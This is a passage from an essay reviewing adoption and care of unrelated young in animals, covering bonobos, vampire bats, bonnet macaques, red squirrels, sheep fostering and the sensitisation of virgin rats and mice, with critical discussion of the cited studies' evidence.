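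Only Marie's case provides evidence about prior ties, because nobody knows who Ruby's mother was. Fula had been near members of Marie's group on seven days, when two groups met, and observers recorded no friendly, sexual or hostile contact between her and any of them. They could have missed some contact, but the last of those meetings took place more than a year before the adoption, and a friendship that observers never recorded is unlikely to have been close.

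Chio's history suggests instead that individuals differ in how likely they are to adopt. In 2018 and again in 2019, she temporarily carried and groomed infants whose mothers were in poor health, the second time four months before she adopted Ruby. In 2016 she carried a dead red-tailed monkey for more than a month. She seems to have been strongly drawn to infants in general, which would make her likely to adopt any infant that turned up alone.

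### Tolerance between groups and a death at Kokolopori

Bonobos are known for peaceful contact between groups. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of such contact in primates, cites a study in which meetings between bonobo groups lasted 12.5 hours on average and members of different groups groomed each other and shared food. Tokuyama and colleagues see the adoptions as examples of this tolerance, and of altruism and a strong attraction to infants. Tolerance could well explain why nobody attacked Flora or Ruby. It explains the adoptions themselves less well, because every adult in the two groups tolerated the infants but only one in each group adopted.

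A more recent case makes it doubtful that a female must tolerate outsiders to care for an outsider's infant. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* (Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues, 2026) describes an encounter between two groups at Kokolopori, also in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in August 2024. One male and four females from the larger group chased a low-ranking female named Rose through the trees and attacked her on the ground. Fifteen minutes later, Curtis, a six-year-old female from the attackers' group, was carrying Rose's 52-day-old daughter, Rouille. The infant clung to Curtis and had no visible injuries.

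Curtis's adolescent brother, Cobain, then took Rouille by force. He held her upside down while she screamed, dropped her from about three metres, dragged her along the ground and pressed her head down with his foot. She later fell another five metres. Curtis picked her up again, and within minutes their mother, Chapman, had her.

Chapman was one of the four females that had attacked Rose. She now held Rouille against her belly, supporting the infant with a hand when on the ground and with her thighs when in the trees. She kept Rouille with her until they nested for the night. Twice the next morning she moved Rouille's head towards her nipples, but observers saw no suckling. Chapman's youngest known offspring was six, so she may have had little or no milk. Rouille grew limp and died that afternoon. Chapman carried the body for two more days.

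The cause of death is uncertain. Gareta García and colleagues found no injury that looked fatal, only a small wound on the left hand, but they think Cobain's handling may have been decisive. Hunger may have contributed, as Rouille had apparently gone more than a day without milk. *Fostering of a wild, injured, juvenile by a neighbouring group*, a report on Barbary macaques, notes that in that species relatives who carry off an infant can kill it through starvation and dehydration. Chapman's care was gentle, but it kept Rouille from her mother, Rose, the only female known to have been nursing her. Rose was at times in the same party as Chapman, but nobody saw her try to recover her daughter. She may have feared another attack.

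Gareta García and colleagues interpret Chapman's behaviour as adoption. It lasted about a day while the infant was alive, far short of the two months ape researchers normally require for adoption, so it is better evidence about what starts care than about what sustains it. They found no sign of kinship through the female line, and the two groups had met only a few times since Rouille's birth. Chapman already had four surviving offspring, so she did not need practice at mothering. Having the infant in her family's possession was enough to prompt maternal care, even though she had been hostile to its mother a few hours earlier.

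The incident is also relevant to the Wamba cases, because nobody saw how Flora and Ruby lost contact with their mothers. They may have been orphans or may have strayed during a meeting between groups. An attack is also possible, although nothing recorded at Wamba suggests one.

Adoptions across groups are also rare in other primates. The review of peaceful contact includes cases in colobus and titi monkeys, and one in snub-nosed monkeys that lasted only a few days. The observers of the titi monkeys suggested that adults were poor at telling infants apart. Bonobos are unlikely to make this mistake, since they remember the voices of group members for years. Marie and Chio probably knew that the infants were outsiders and cared for them anyway, so mistaken identity probably does not explain their care, even if it was a by-product of maternal responses.

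### A vampire bat that adopted her partner's pup

The adoption took place while Razik and colleagues were studying how vampire bats form relationships with strangers. They had caught adult females at three sites in Panama and put them together in an outdoor flight cage. They chose distant sites so that bats from different sites would be unrelated and unfamiliar. Two of the females, Lilith and BD, came from places 340 km apart. The researchers report no genetic test, but close kinship over such a distance is very unlikely.

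Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, which lick it from the donor's mouth. The researchers used infrared cameras to sample 652 hours of behaviour over about four months, and recorded every bout of grooming or mouth-licking that lasted at least five seconds. They also isolated up to three bats a day and kept them without food for 23 hours to encourage sharing.

BD joined the colony in early July 2019, when Lilith was pregnant. Lilith gave birth five weeks after they met. The two began to groom each other about equally and increasingly often, and BD became Lilith's main grooming partner and food donor. BD accounted for 47 percent of the time Lilith spent licking other bats' mouths.

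Lilith died 19 days after giving birth, probably of a gastrointestinal illness. Video suggests that BD had already begun nursing the pup. On the day Lilith died, the researchers pressed milk from BD's nipple, although BD had shown no sign of pregnancy or milk production when she arrived. After Lilith's death, BD groomed the pup for 47 seconds more per hour than before and fed it regurgitated blood for 15 seconds more per hour.

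None of the 20 other adult females increased their care nearly as much, and many never groomed or fed the pup. BD's care was also specific to this pup, which she groomed for an average of 52 seconds per hour, compared with four seconds or less for each of the other juveniles in the colony. She was not an exceptionally helpful bat in general, since she ranked fifth in how much she groomed and fed other adult females.

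Razik and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.048 that BD would show the largest increase by chance, which is 1 in 21, because 21 adult females were present. Some female always shows the largest increase, so the test is circular if we single out BD because she adopted the pup. The test is fair if we single her out because she was already the mother's closest partner, but with one orphan and 21 females, the probability can never be lower than 1 in 21. In a second test, BD's increase was much too large to be ordinary variation (p = 0.007 for grooming). This confirms that she treated the pup differently from how other females did, but doesn't show that her bond with Lilith was the reason.

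Unlike the other females, BD and BSCS had spent almost two years in captivity for an earlier study, and BSCS also groomed the pup noticeably more after Lilith died. Razik and colleagues speculate that captivity makes adoption more likely. The bats lived in a cage about two metres across, so no female could avoid a hungry pup for long, and most of them received cattle blood every night without having to hunt.

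Adoption would probably be a far greater burden on a female in the wild than in captivity. Vampire bats have one pup at a time, after a pregnancy of five to seven months, and wean it at about nine months, whereas most related bats wean theirs within three. Females can breed all year round, so a female that nurses another's pup presumably delays having her own. Even in captivity, adoption may have harmed BD's relationships with other adult females. After Lilith's death, she fell from third to ninth in how much she groomed them and from eighth to twelfth in how much she fed them.

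The study ended seven weeks after Lilith's death, while BD was still nursing the pup. The pup was months away from weaning, and nobody knows whether she would have reached independence.

### Bonnet macaques: several caregivers and one survivor

Anand and colleagues studied two groups of wild bonnet macaques in Kerala, southern India. Four mothers disappeared from one group on the same day in August 2021, and a fifth disappeared from the other group in October. Each left an infant. Most of these orphans had several occasional caregivers, unlike the vampire bat pup, which had one devoted adopter. Anand and colleagues call it debatable whether this care counts as adoption.

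| Infant | Age when orphaned | Mother's rank | Caregivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 4 weeks | Low | A subadult female | Disappeared after about a week |
| NM | 5 months | Middle | A subadult female and a juvenile male, both briefly | Disappeared after 26 days |
| SI | 2 months | Middle | Three subadult females; occasionally a juvenile male | Disappeared after about three months |
| BB | 2 months | High | An old female; also a juvenile and three adult females | Disappeared after about six weeks |
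| TH | 3.5 months | Highest | The top-ranking male, a subadult female and several younger males | Alive ten months later |

Anand and colleagues had no genetic data, so they could not confirm that any of these caregivers were unrelated to the orphans. Female bonnet macaques stay in the group they were born in, so the subadult females that did much of the carrying could have been the orphans' sisters or cousins. The researchers think the top-ranking male probably cared for TH because the two were related, but they could not test this either.

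The evidence on earlier ties is indirect. High-ranking mothers had received more grooming, and their orphans had more caregivers. Anand and colleagues infer that existing relationships helped the orphans, but they measured the total grooming each mother received, which does not show whether the monkeys who carried her infant had groomed her. One subadult female carried three of the four orphans in her group, and the mothers of those three were of low, middle and the highest rank. She may have had ties to all three mothers, but a general interest in infants would explain her behaviour more simply.

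Practice for motherhood is more plausible as an explanation here than among the bonobos, because the subadult females were within a breeding season or two of their first pregnancies. But it does not explain why males of various ages also helped.

Anand and colleagues also report that each additional caregiver was associated with about 1.5 times longer survival. Their statistical model estimated six coefficients from five infants, which is too little data to separate the effect of the number of caregivers from the effects of age, sex and the mother's rank. Infants that survived longer may also have had more time to gain caregivers. One of the young males that carried TH did not start until the third month, long after SR and NM had disappeared.

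After losing her mother, the infant BB repeatedly approached an old female that had not given birth for at least five years, and this seems to be how she gained her main caregiver. The female at first rejected BB's attempts to climb on her or suckle, but carried and held her from the next day on. An observer who arrived a week after a relationship started this way could mistake it for a prior tie.

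### How much a prior tie explains

In the best-documented case without a prior tie, a bottlenose dolphin adopted a calf near Mikura Island. Observers had recorded her and the calf's mother during the same observation period 16 times but never saw them touch or swim side by side. According to *A wild Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin adopts a socially and genetically distant neonate*, the calf had spent time near three other females while his mother was alive, but none of them adopted him. The researchers suspect that the calf attached himself to the adopter, who could easily have swum away but did not. He grew thinner than other calves, and observers eventually stopped seeing him with her.

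Female vampire bats have also adopted pups without having known the pups or their mothers. Razik and colleagues cite the zoologist Uwe Schmidt, who reported that females in his captive colony adopted newly caught pups whose mothers had died on the way to the laboratory, and began to produce milk for them. Schmidt gave no number of cases, and captivity may have encouraged these adoptions, as it may have encouraged BD's.

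A prior tie is therefore not necessary, but it may affect which adult adopts and how soon. Razik and colleagues predict that if females are more willing to help the offspring of close partners, vampire bat pups should tend to inherit their mothers' relationships. BD had both a bond with Lilith and weeks of contact with the pup, so we cannot tell from her case, or from those of the Taï males, which of the two mattered. An experiment could separate them by keeping a mother's main partner away from the pup, then letting the orphaned pup choose between that partner and a female who knew the pup but not its mother.

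The tie also does little to explain why adoption evolved, because a dead mother cannot return a favour and the orphan would have to repay the adopter instead. If adoption benefits the adopter, Razik and colleagues expect vampire bats to favour female pups, which stay in the colony. Lilith's pup was female, but one case is not enough to show a preference. The researchers also find it hard to see why a bat seeking a partner would invest in an infant when an adult could repay her much sooner.

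Until someone finds such repayment, the by-product explanation fits these cases better. In this account, prior ties help determine which animals respond to an orphan as a parent would. BD's bond with Lilith may explain why BD adopted the pup when 20 other females did not, but not why a female with no pup of her own could start producing milk for it.

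## Red squirrels and sheep: care that stays with kin or with one's own young

Some female bonobos and vampire bats have cared for infants whose mothers they barely knew. If such care is a by-product of maternal responses, we also need to explain why it is so rare in other species, even when a female has milk and a hungry infant is nearby. Red squirrels and sheep are two such species that researchers have studied in detail. Red squirrels have adopted orphaned relatives but no unrelated orphans, and a ewe drives away every lamb except the one she bonded with after giving birth.

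### Five adoptions in 19 years

North American red squirrels live alone, and each adult defends a territory year-round. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, used 19 years of records from a population in Yukon, Canada. Apart from mating and contact within families, only 307 of 54,785 recorded behaviours were physical interactions between adults, and all were chases of intruders. Their solitary life makes red squirrels useful for testing kin selection, because a female has no group to enlarge by adopting and, unlike many social animals, can come across unrelated orphans as well as related ones.

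The researchers marked pups at birth, tagged them at 25 days and followed 6,793 young from 2,230 litters. They found five adoptions. King and colleagues compare a squirrel adoption rate of 0.2 percent with the 3 percent they found in kangaroos, but the squirrel figure is per litter and the kangaroo figure is per young animal. Per young animal, the squirrel rate is 0.07 percent.

Adoption was rare mainly because squirrels seldom had the opportunity. In 34 cases, including the five adoptions, an orphaned litter had another female with milk living within 75 m. In seven of these cases, an available female had a relatedness to the orphans of at least 0.125 through the maternal line. Five of those seven litters were adopted, and none of the other 27 were. In each adoption, only one of the two to four available females was a relative. If adopters had been chosen at random from these females, the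 chance that all five would be relatives would have been 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, or about 1 percent.

Four of the adopted young were 43 to 63 days old, about the age when squirrels first leave the nest, and may have walked to the adopter's nest themselves. The fifth was too young to walk there, so the adopter presumably carried it. When researchers found it in the nest, it weighed 20.6 g, while its littermates averaged 13.7 g, and its DNA matched that of a pup born six days earlier in a neighbouring litter.

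### One adoption worked through Hamilton's rule

Gorrell and colleagues estimated the costs and benefits of adoption from 753 breeding records. For each litter size, they calculated a pup's chance of surviving until the following spring, when it could breed. The benefit was the orphan's chance of survival in its new litter, assuming it would otherwise die. The cost was the reduction in survival among the adopter's own pups, multiplied by her relatedness of 0.5 to them. The study of long-tailed tits also used this weighted method.

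The female that adopted the 20.6 g pup already had four pups of her own. A pup's chance of surviving was 0.247 in a litter of four and 0.212 in a litter of five. Each of her pups therefore lost 0.035, which comes to 0.14 for all four, and half of that gives a cost of 0.070. The benefit to the orphan was 0.212. Genetic markers put its relatedness to the adopter at 0.368, so the net effect was:

rb − c = 0.368 × 0.212 − 0.070 = 0.008

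The paper gives only the net effects, but one can calculate b and c from them for all seven cases in which a relative was available.

| Female's own litter | Outcome | r | b | c | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None left | Adopted | 0.125 | 0.353 | 0 | 0.0441 |
| None left | Adopted | 0.25 | 0.353 | 0 | 0.0882 |
| 2 pups | Adopted (two cases) | 0.125 | 0.283 | 0.035 | 0.0002 |
| 4 pups | Adopted | 0.368 | 0.212 | 0.070 | 0.0079 |
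| 3 pups | Not adopted (two cases) | 0.125 | 0.247 | 0.053 | −0.0217 |

All five adoptions satisfy Hamilton's rule and both refusals fail it, as Gorrell and colleagues emphasise. However, three of the five adoptions are weak evidence because their net effects are so close to zero. The female with four pups needed a relatedness of at least 0.33 to satisfy the rule, and the estimate of 0.368 has a standard error of 0.158. Family records show that she and the orphan had the same mother. If their fathers were different and unrelated, their relatedness was 0.25 and the net effect was −0.017. If they had the same father, their relatedness was 0.5 and the net effect was 0.036. For the two females with litters of two, the net effect was only 0.0002. Just rounding the survival model's coefficients to two decimal places, as the paper prints them, makes the net effect negative for all three adoptions.

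The other two adopters had lost their litters but still had milk. Since they had no pups left to harm, adopting any relative would have satisfied the rule. The same calculation favored adopting two orphans, but each took only one, though the researchers could not confirm that a second orphan was still alive.

The estimates of b and c may also both be too high. The four older orphans were one to four weeks from weaning, so some might have survived alone, which would make b too high. They also needed milk for only a short time, which would make c too high. Earlier experiments do support a cost to raising extra pups, since adding pups to a litter lowered the survival of the young, though not the mother's survival or later breeding. The study is strong evidence that red squirrels adopt relatives rather than strangers, but weak evidence that they do so only when the benefit exceeds the cost.

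### How a solitary squirrel might recognise an orphaned relative

Red squirrels do not seem to favour their own pups over others in the nest. When researchers swapped pups between litters, foster pups grew as fast as the females' own. Gorrell and colleagues therefore suggest that females recognise an orphan's mother before she dies, rather than the orphan itself.

She could do this by sound. Red squirrels defend their territories with a call, the rattle. Shonfield (2017) reports that each squirrel's rattle is distinctive, and that in earlier playback experiments squirrels responded differently to the rattles of kin and non-kin, whether or not the callers were neighbours. Experiments that removed territory owners showed that squirrels quickly notice when a neighbour has gone. A female might therefore recognise a neighbour's rattle as a relative's, notice when it stops, and then accept or fetch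 a pup from that territory, though nobody has tested this whole sequence.

A female squirrel may know which neighbours are relatives because she grew up with them. Wilson (2015) notes that mothers sometimes hand over their territories to their young, and that relatives occasionally share a nest in winter. The female with four pups had the same mother as the orphan she adopted, so she had probably been raised by the neighbour whose pup she took in. The other adopters were as closely related to the orphans as sisters, mothers or daughters of the orphans' mothers would be. Early familiarity could therefore have been the kin cue in all five cases, as it seems to be among chimpanzee siblings.

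A simpler explanation could account for the four older orphans. If relatives tend to settle nearest each other, a wandering orphan will often reach a relative's nest first, and a female that accepts any pup in her nest will then adopt mostly kin. Gorrell and colleagues report that all the adopters lived within 75 m, but not whether relatives lived closer than the other available females. This explanation cannot explain the adoption of the pup that was too young to walk.

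### How a ewe bonds with her lamb

Unlike a squirrel, a ewe checks each lamb that tries to suckle. She recognizes her own by its smell, which she learns soon after giving birth.

Hormones prepare a ewe to care for a lamb but do not make her maternal by themselves. For *Importance of progesterone and estrogen priming for the induction of maternal behavior*, Kendrick and Keverne (1991) gave progesterone and oestrogen to ewes whose ovaries they had removed. After 48 hours of oestrogen, the ewes were no more maternal and no less aggressive towards lambs than ewes injected with oil. The researchers then mechanically stimulated the birth canal for five minutes to mimic birth. Experienced mothers that had received oestrogen then responded to lambs maternally, for example with low-pitched bleats. According to *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* (Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias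 and colleagues, 2022), this stimulation releases oxytocin, a hormone that also acts in the brain and promotes maternal behaviour.

Birth also changes how a ewe reacts to amniotic fluid, which covers the newborn. Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved*, describe tests in which ewes chose between two food troughs, one smeared with the fluid. Ewes avoided the fluid throughout pregnancy but were strongly attracted to it around birth. Fluid from any sheep attracts them then, so it helps a ewe accept whichever newborn she meets. She learns the lamb's individual smell as she licks off the fluid.

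Most ewes form this bond within two hours. By four hours, at least 80 percent accept only their own lamb at the udder (Poindron, Otal and colleagues, 2010, *Amniotic fluid is important for the maintenance of maternal responsiveness*). In one earlier study, about 30 percent were already selective when their lamb was born, perhaps because they had licked up fluid from the ground after their waters broke.

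Once a ewe has bonded with her lamb, she rejects other lambs, often by butting them. In *Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation*, researchers tested ewes about two hours after lambing. Experienced mothers made an average of 3.4 aggressive acts towards a strange lamb and 0.08 towards their own, while first-time mothers averaged 1.0 towards a strange lamb and none towards their own. A ewe also learns to recognise her lamb by sight and sound, and can identify it from a distance by about 12 hours after birth, according to *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare*.

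### Experiments that blocked or reopened the bond

Keller and Lévy report that ewes nursed strange lambs as readily as their own after researchers destroyed the lining of the nose with zinc sulphate or cut the olfactory nerves. This is the clearest evidence that ewes depend on smell to choose which lambs to nurse. First-time mothers without a sense of smell also licked their newborns less and made fewer maternal bleats, so smell strengthens care as well as restricting it. Cutting the nerves from the vomeronasal organ, a separate scent organ that is important in rodents, left ewes as selective as before. One study found the opposite pattern, but Keller and Lévy attribute its failure with zinc sulphate to using far too little, about 2 ml per nostril compared with 50 ml in the other experiments.

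Researchers recorded from ewes' mitral cells, which pass signals from the olfactory bulb to the rest of the brain. None of the cells responded to lamb smells during pregnancy, but many did after birth, and a few responded most to the ewe's own lamb. *Formation of olfactory memories mediated by nitric oxide* (Kendrick, Guevara-Guzman and colleagues, 1997) links learning a lamb's smell to changes in these cells' connections. Noradrenaline released at birth makes such changes easier. When researchers blocked noradrenaline in the olfactory bulb, fewer ewes learned their lamb's smell, although the treated ewes still cared for their lambs.

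The amygdala, which receives signals from the olfactory bulb, is also necessary for a ewe to learn her lamb's smell. In *Cortical and medial amygdala are both involved* (2004), Keller, Perrin and colleagues infused the anaesthetic lidocaine into one of three parts of each ewe's amygdala during the first eight hours after she gave birth. Ewes with an inactive cortical or medial amygdala did not learn their lamb's smell, and they let strange lambs suckle. Ewes with an inactive basolateral amygdala learned normally, as did ewes that received only artificial brain fluid. Further tests showed that lidocaine had stopped ewes from forming the memory, but not from smelling or from recalling a smell they had already learned.

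New nerve cells seem to contribute too. In *Disruption of adult olfactory neurogenesis induces deficits in maternal behavior in sheep*, Coronas, Meurisse and colleagues (2018) used a drug to reduce the production of new cells in ewes' olfactory systems. They then let the ewes choose between their own lamb and a strange one, both anaesthetised so that only smell could distinguish them. Ewes whose cell production fell by more than 70 percent could not tell the lambs apart. These ewes also made fewer maternal bleats in the first hours after giving birth.

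Different brain regions drive the care itself, so a ewe can care for lambs without being selective. Jamieson and Kohl report that damage to the medial preoptic area (MPOA), a region of the hypothalamus that starts and organises parental behaviour in mammals, disrupts maternal behaviour in sheep. Recognition and aggression are also partly separate. Coria-Avila and colleagues note that reducing activity in the prefrontal cortex makes ewes less aggressive towards strange lambs, although they still recognise their own.

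Poindron and colleagues tested whether keeping a ewe away from amniotic fluid would prevent the bond. They took newborn lambs from 47 experienced mothers and returned them 20 minutes later, some after a thorough wash. For the next four hours, some lambs were loose in the pen with their mothers and others were in a wire cage that prevented contact. They then tested each ewe with two strange lambs, one washed and one unwashed, and with her own.

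Neither washing nor caging by itself made much difference to whether ewes accepted their own lambs. When the researchers did both, 7 of 15 ewes rejected their own lambs, compared with none of the 10 control ewes. Of the eight that still accepted their own lambs, only three rejected both strange ones. This was the lowest proportion in any group, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. Ewes whose own lambs had been washed were also more likely to accept washed strange lambs, but not unwashed ones. The researchers conclude that amniotic fluid both attracts the mother and carries part of the lamb's individual smell.

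Stimulating the birth canal can reopen the period when a ewe learns to bond with a lamb. In *Vaginocervical stimulation of Ewes induces the rapid formation of a new bond* (2010), Lévy, Keller and colleagues let ewes bond with their lambs for two hours, then took the lambs away and stimulated the birth canal for 10 minutes. Of these ewes, 24 then spent two hours with an unfamiliar lamb and 26 were left alone. Another 14 ewes received no stimulation. The stimulated ewes could bond with the unfamiliar lamb and kept their bond with their own.

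### How shepherds get a ewe to accept a strange lamb

Shepherds who need a foster mother for an orphan use several of the same mechanisms. One method is to cover the orphan in birth fluid just after a ewe has lambed, when the fluid attracts her. Fluid from her own lamb suppresses her aggression best. Fluid from another ewe is less reliable because, as Poindron and colleagues point out, it also carries a stranger's smell.

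If the ewe has already bonded with her lamb, the shepherd can transfer its smell to the orphan. Oregon State University Extension's *How to get ewes to adopt orphan lambs* recommends dressing both lambs in cloth jackets for 24 hours. The shepherd then takes the ewe out of earshot for three hours so that the lambs get hungry, swaps the jackets, and puts the lambs in with her, leaving the swapped jackets on for 48 hours. *Fostering lambs by odor transfer* reports that many ewes will accept a strange lamb alongside their own if its jacket carries their own lamb's smell.

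Chemists have not been able to reproduce this smell. Keller and Lévy describe a study that identified 133 volatile compounds in the wool of Merino lambs. The researchers mixed synthetic versions to match the scent of each ewe's own lamb and sprayed the mixtures on jackets, but the ewes rejected unfamiliar lambs wearing the jackets. The real scent must contain compounds that the mixtures lacked, or the same compounds in different proportions.

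Shepherds can also stimulate the birth canal by hand. In *A Biological Trick for Fostering Lambs and Kids*, Pettifor advises doing this within 24 to 26 hours of birth and says that it becomes harder as time passes. This agrees with the experiments that Coria-Avila and colleagues review, in which stimulation helped ewes accept a strange lamb up to 27.5 hours after giving birth.

Restraining the ewe's head so that she cannot drive the lamb away is less effective than using birth fluid. In a trial described in Farmers Weekly's *Ewe fostering proves best for lambs*, restraint had a success rate of 64 percent. The other ewes still rejected the lamb when the farmers released them after four days, so days of suckling do not always create a bond. Restrained ewes also had higher heart rates and more of the stress hormone cortisol.

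Even a ewe that has not recently given birth can bond with a lamb. In *Successful fostering of orphan lambs by non-pregnant ewes induced to lactate*, researchers gave ewes hormones for six weeks to make them produce milk, then gave each one an orphan. The ewes were indifferent at first and needed mild restraint, but one bonded strongly within 80 minutes, four within 10 hours and one within 24 hours. The lambs needed extra milk for the first four to six days, after which the ewes reared them alone. The trial was small, but it suggests that birth makes bonding much easier but is not essential.

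These methods work because the ewe responds to a smell she has learned and does not detect kinship itself. She will nurse an unrelated lamb that carries the right smell, and the washing and caging experiment shows that she may reject her own lamb if she has had no chance to learn its smell. Part of that smell may reflect kinship, since twins have very similar scents, but a ewe does not need to compare a lamb with herself or her relatives. In nature, the newborn she licks just after giving birth is almost always her own, so learning its smell reliably directs her milk to her own offspring.

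### Why sheep are selective at the udder and squirrels are not selective in the nest

Sheep and squirrels face different risks of caring for the wrong young. A lamb should be standing within about half an hour of birth and usually suckles within one or two hours. When several ewes in a flock lamb at about the same time, a lamb can easily reach the wrong udder. A ewe that nursed every lamb would lose milk that her own lamb needed. In terms of the two-error calculation, many of the lambs that approach a ewe may not be hers, and she can easily check by smell.

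A squirrel pup stays in its nest for about six weeks, on a territory that its mother defends against other squirrels. She therefore has little to gain from checking whether the pups in her nest are her own, which could explain why foster pups grow as well as her own do. She risks rearing the wrong pup only when one arrives from outside or she fetches one herself, and in those cases she seems to favour relatives.

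Coria-Avila and colleagues describe the same contrast across more species. Mothers of mobile young, such as sheep and horses, are selective within hours of birth, while rats, dogs and pigs accept strange young over a much longer period. Pigs are hoofed animals like sheep but give birth in nests, which suggests that the difference depends on how the young live and not only on ancestry. A handful of species cannot establish this, however, and mothers of mobile young do not always recognise them precisely. Young kangaroos move about in groups with other mothers and young, but King and colleagues suspect that kangaroo mothers are poor at recognising their own.

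## Rats and mice: how non-parents come to care for strangers' pups

A female rat that has never mated can become maternal without giving birth. If she lives with other rats' pups for about a week, she stops avoiding them and begins to care for them, a change biologists call sensitisation. A ewe, by contrast, usually becomes maternal when she gives birth, and then accepts only her own lamb. Sensitisation is directly relevant to care for strangers because the experimenter chooses the pups and none of them are the female's own. The experimenter also controls how long she spends with pups and which other animals are with her, which nobody can do with wild apes.

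### A week with foster pups

The psychologist Jay Rosenblatt published the standard experiment in 1967. He kept foster pups in a virgin female rat's cage 24 hours a day and replaced them daily with other young pups until she behaved maternally. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* (Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about 6 to 8 days, although some females need only 2 and others as many as 11. *Wired for motherhood* (Martín-Sánchez, Valera-Marín and colleagues, 2015) reports that the female first avoids the pups, tolerates them after two or three days and cares for them after five to seven. She builds a nest, carries the pups to it, licks them and crouches over them like a nursing mother. Coria-Avila and colleagues report that male rats also start caring for pups after about a week of daily exposure.

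Rosenblatt's females must have been becoming responsive to pups in general rather than bonding with particular ones, because the pups changed every day. The vampire bat BD, by contrast, groomed one orphan and largely ignored the other juveniles in her cage. Weeks of contact may have made her readier to adopt, but sensitisation like that seen in rats would not explain why she favoured one orphan.

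Females without ovaries sensitise, and Jamieson and Kohl note that females without a pituitary gland do too. Hormones still speed up the process. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues cite experiments in which virgins became maternal sooner after a transfusion of blood from a rat giving birth, or after treatment with a combination of progesterone, oestradiol and prolactin. They conclude that sensitisation apparently depends on hormones. The surgical experiments show that it can happen without those of the ovaries and pituitary, but the brain also makes its own oxytocin. Jamieson and Kohl report that repeated exposure to pups raises oxytocin levels in female mice, and that artificially activating oxytocin neurons is enough to make virgins retrieve pups. Sensitisation therefore probably involves hormones of some kind, although it does not require pregnancy hormones.

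The effect lasts for weeks or months. Pérez-Gozalbo and colleagues point out that sensitised virgins still find pups less rewarding than mothers do.

### Virgin mice learn within three days

Mice change much faster than rats. Glat, Gundacker and colleagues (2022), in *An accessory prefrontal cortex–thalamus circuit sculpts maternal behavior in virgin female mice*, timed how long females took to carry scattered pups back to the nest on three consecutive days. The ten virgins took an average of 402 seconds on the first day, 168 on the second and 73 on the third. Mothers took 67 seconds on the first day, and by the third day the virgins were no longer significantly slower than them. In separate 15-minute observations, the time virgins spent crouching over, licking and covering pups rose from 343 to 634 seconds.

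Foster mothers in the same study took 57 seconds on the first day, about the same as biological mothers with their own pups. This fits the evidence that mothers of nest-bound young do not check whose pups they are tending.

The pups' growth from day to day probably does not explain the virgins' improvement. Virgins that first met two-day-old pups took 397 seconds, almost exactly as long as those that first met newborns. The stage of the female's ovarian cycle made no detectable difference either, but with only four females in each group, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. When Glat and colleagues retested virgins three weeks later, the females took 98 seconds on the first day. The researchers call the acquired behaviour irrevocable, but a three-week interval is too short to establish that.

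The species may differ partly because virgin mice have less fear to overcome. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues found that virgin mice approached and sniffed the first pup as quickly as mothers did. The virgins also rarely adopted the low, stretched posture mice use to investigate something frightening. Virgin rats, by contrast, avoid pups during their first days with them.

### Why virgin rats living with a mother did not sensitise

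Virgin mice that live with a mother and her litter are constantly exposed to pups, and this reliably produces sensitisation. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues compared seven mothers with seven "godmothers", virgins that had each lived with a mother and her pups since the birth, and with eight virgins that spent only two hours a day with foster pups. Godmothers gave full maternal care at their first test, two days after the birth. In that test, they were slower than mothers to pick up the first pup but spent more time crouching over the pups. The other virgins gave full care after two sessions.

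Pérez-Gozalbo and colleagues used a similar arrangement with rats and got the opposite result. Ten virgin females each lived with a pregnant female and stayed with her after she gave birth. Starting four or five days after the birth, the researchers took the pups away for an hour each day, then scattered them in the cage and filmed both females. The mothers retrieved the pups, but none of the virgins did. By the last test, the virgins had lived with pups for eight or nine days, long enough for most of Rosenblatt's females to become maternal.

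| Virgins | Contact with pups | Mother present at the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's rats | Foster pups all day, replaced daily | No | Care after about 6 to 8 days |
| Rats of Pérez-Gozalbo and colleagues | One growing litter for 8 or 9 days | Yes | No care |
| Godmother mice | One growing litter from birth | No | Full care at the first test |
| Mice with daily sessions | Foster pups for 2 hours a day | No | Full care after two sessions |

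Pérez-Gozalbo and colleagues saw no clear aggression towards the virgins, but they suspect that the mother, by spending most of her time in the nest, prevented them from touching the pups and smelling them closely. This is plausible, but it does not explain why mothers did not hinder the godmother mice. Perhaps mice need so little contact with pups that they get enough while the mother is away from the nest.

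The tests also differed in whether the mother was present. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues removed her just before each test, so the godmother was alone with the pups. The rat mothers stayed in the cage and could gather the pups before the virgins reacted, so a virgin that had become willing to retrieve pups might have had none left to retrieve.

Evidence from the rats' brains makes such hidden sensitisation less likely. After four days in which the pups had always returned, the researchers withheld them from half of the pairs on the final day. In the mothers, this activated cells in the tail of the ventral tegmental area, which inhibit dopamine neurons and respond when an expected reward fails to appear. The virgins did not show this response, which suggests that they did not find pups rewarding. But each group had only five females, so the study might have missed a weak response in a sensitised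 virgin.

The pups' age may also have mattered. Rosenblatt kept the pups young by replacing them daily, whereas the 2025 litters were about a week old by the time a typical virgin would have been ready to care for them. If older pups trigger care less strongly, the virgins may have become ready too late. Researchers could find out which of these differences was responsible by giving fresh litters to virgins that live with a mother, and by testing those virgins alone.

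### Learning to care by watching a mother

Godmother mice were exposed to the mother as well as her pups. Jamieson and Kohl describe experiments in which virgin mice that lived with a mother began retrieving pups sooner. Part of the effect depended on seeing her, and part came from what the researchers called shepherding, in which the mother steered the virgin towards the pups or the nest.

When a virgin female watches a mother retrieve a pup, oxytocin neurons in the virgin's hypothalamus become active. These neurons receive signals from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that handles visual information, and send signals to the auditory cortex, which responds to pup calls. Both connections help virgins learn to care for pups, and they plausibly link what a virgin sees to how she responds when a pup calls.

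It is less clear that virgin mice learn by imitation. Jamieson and Kohl cite a preprint in which virgins became more parental after seeing videos of adult mice in situations unrelated to parenting. If other laboratories confirm this, seeing other mice may simply arouse the observer and make her more responsive to pups. To separate the two explanations, researchers could let some virgins watch a mother retrieve pups and others watch an equally active female with no pups. Almost all of this evidence comes from female mice, and researchers have done little comparable work on males or other rodents.

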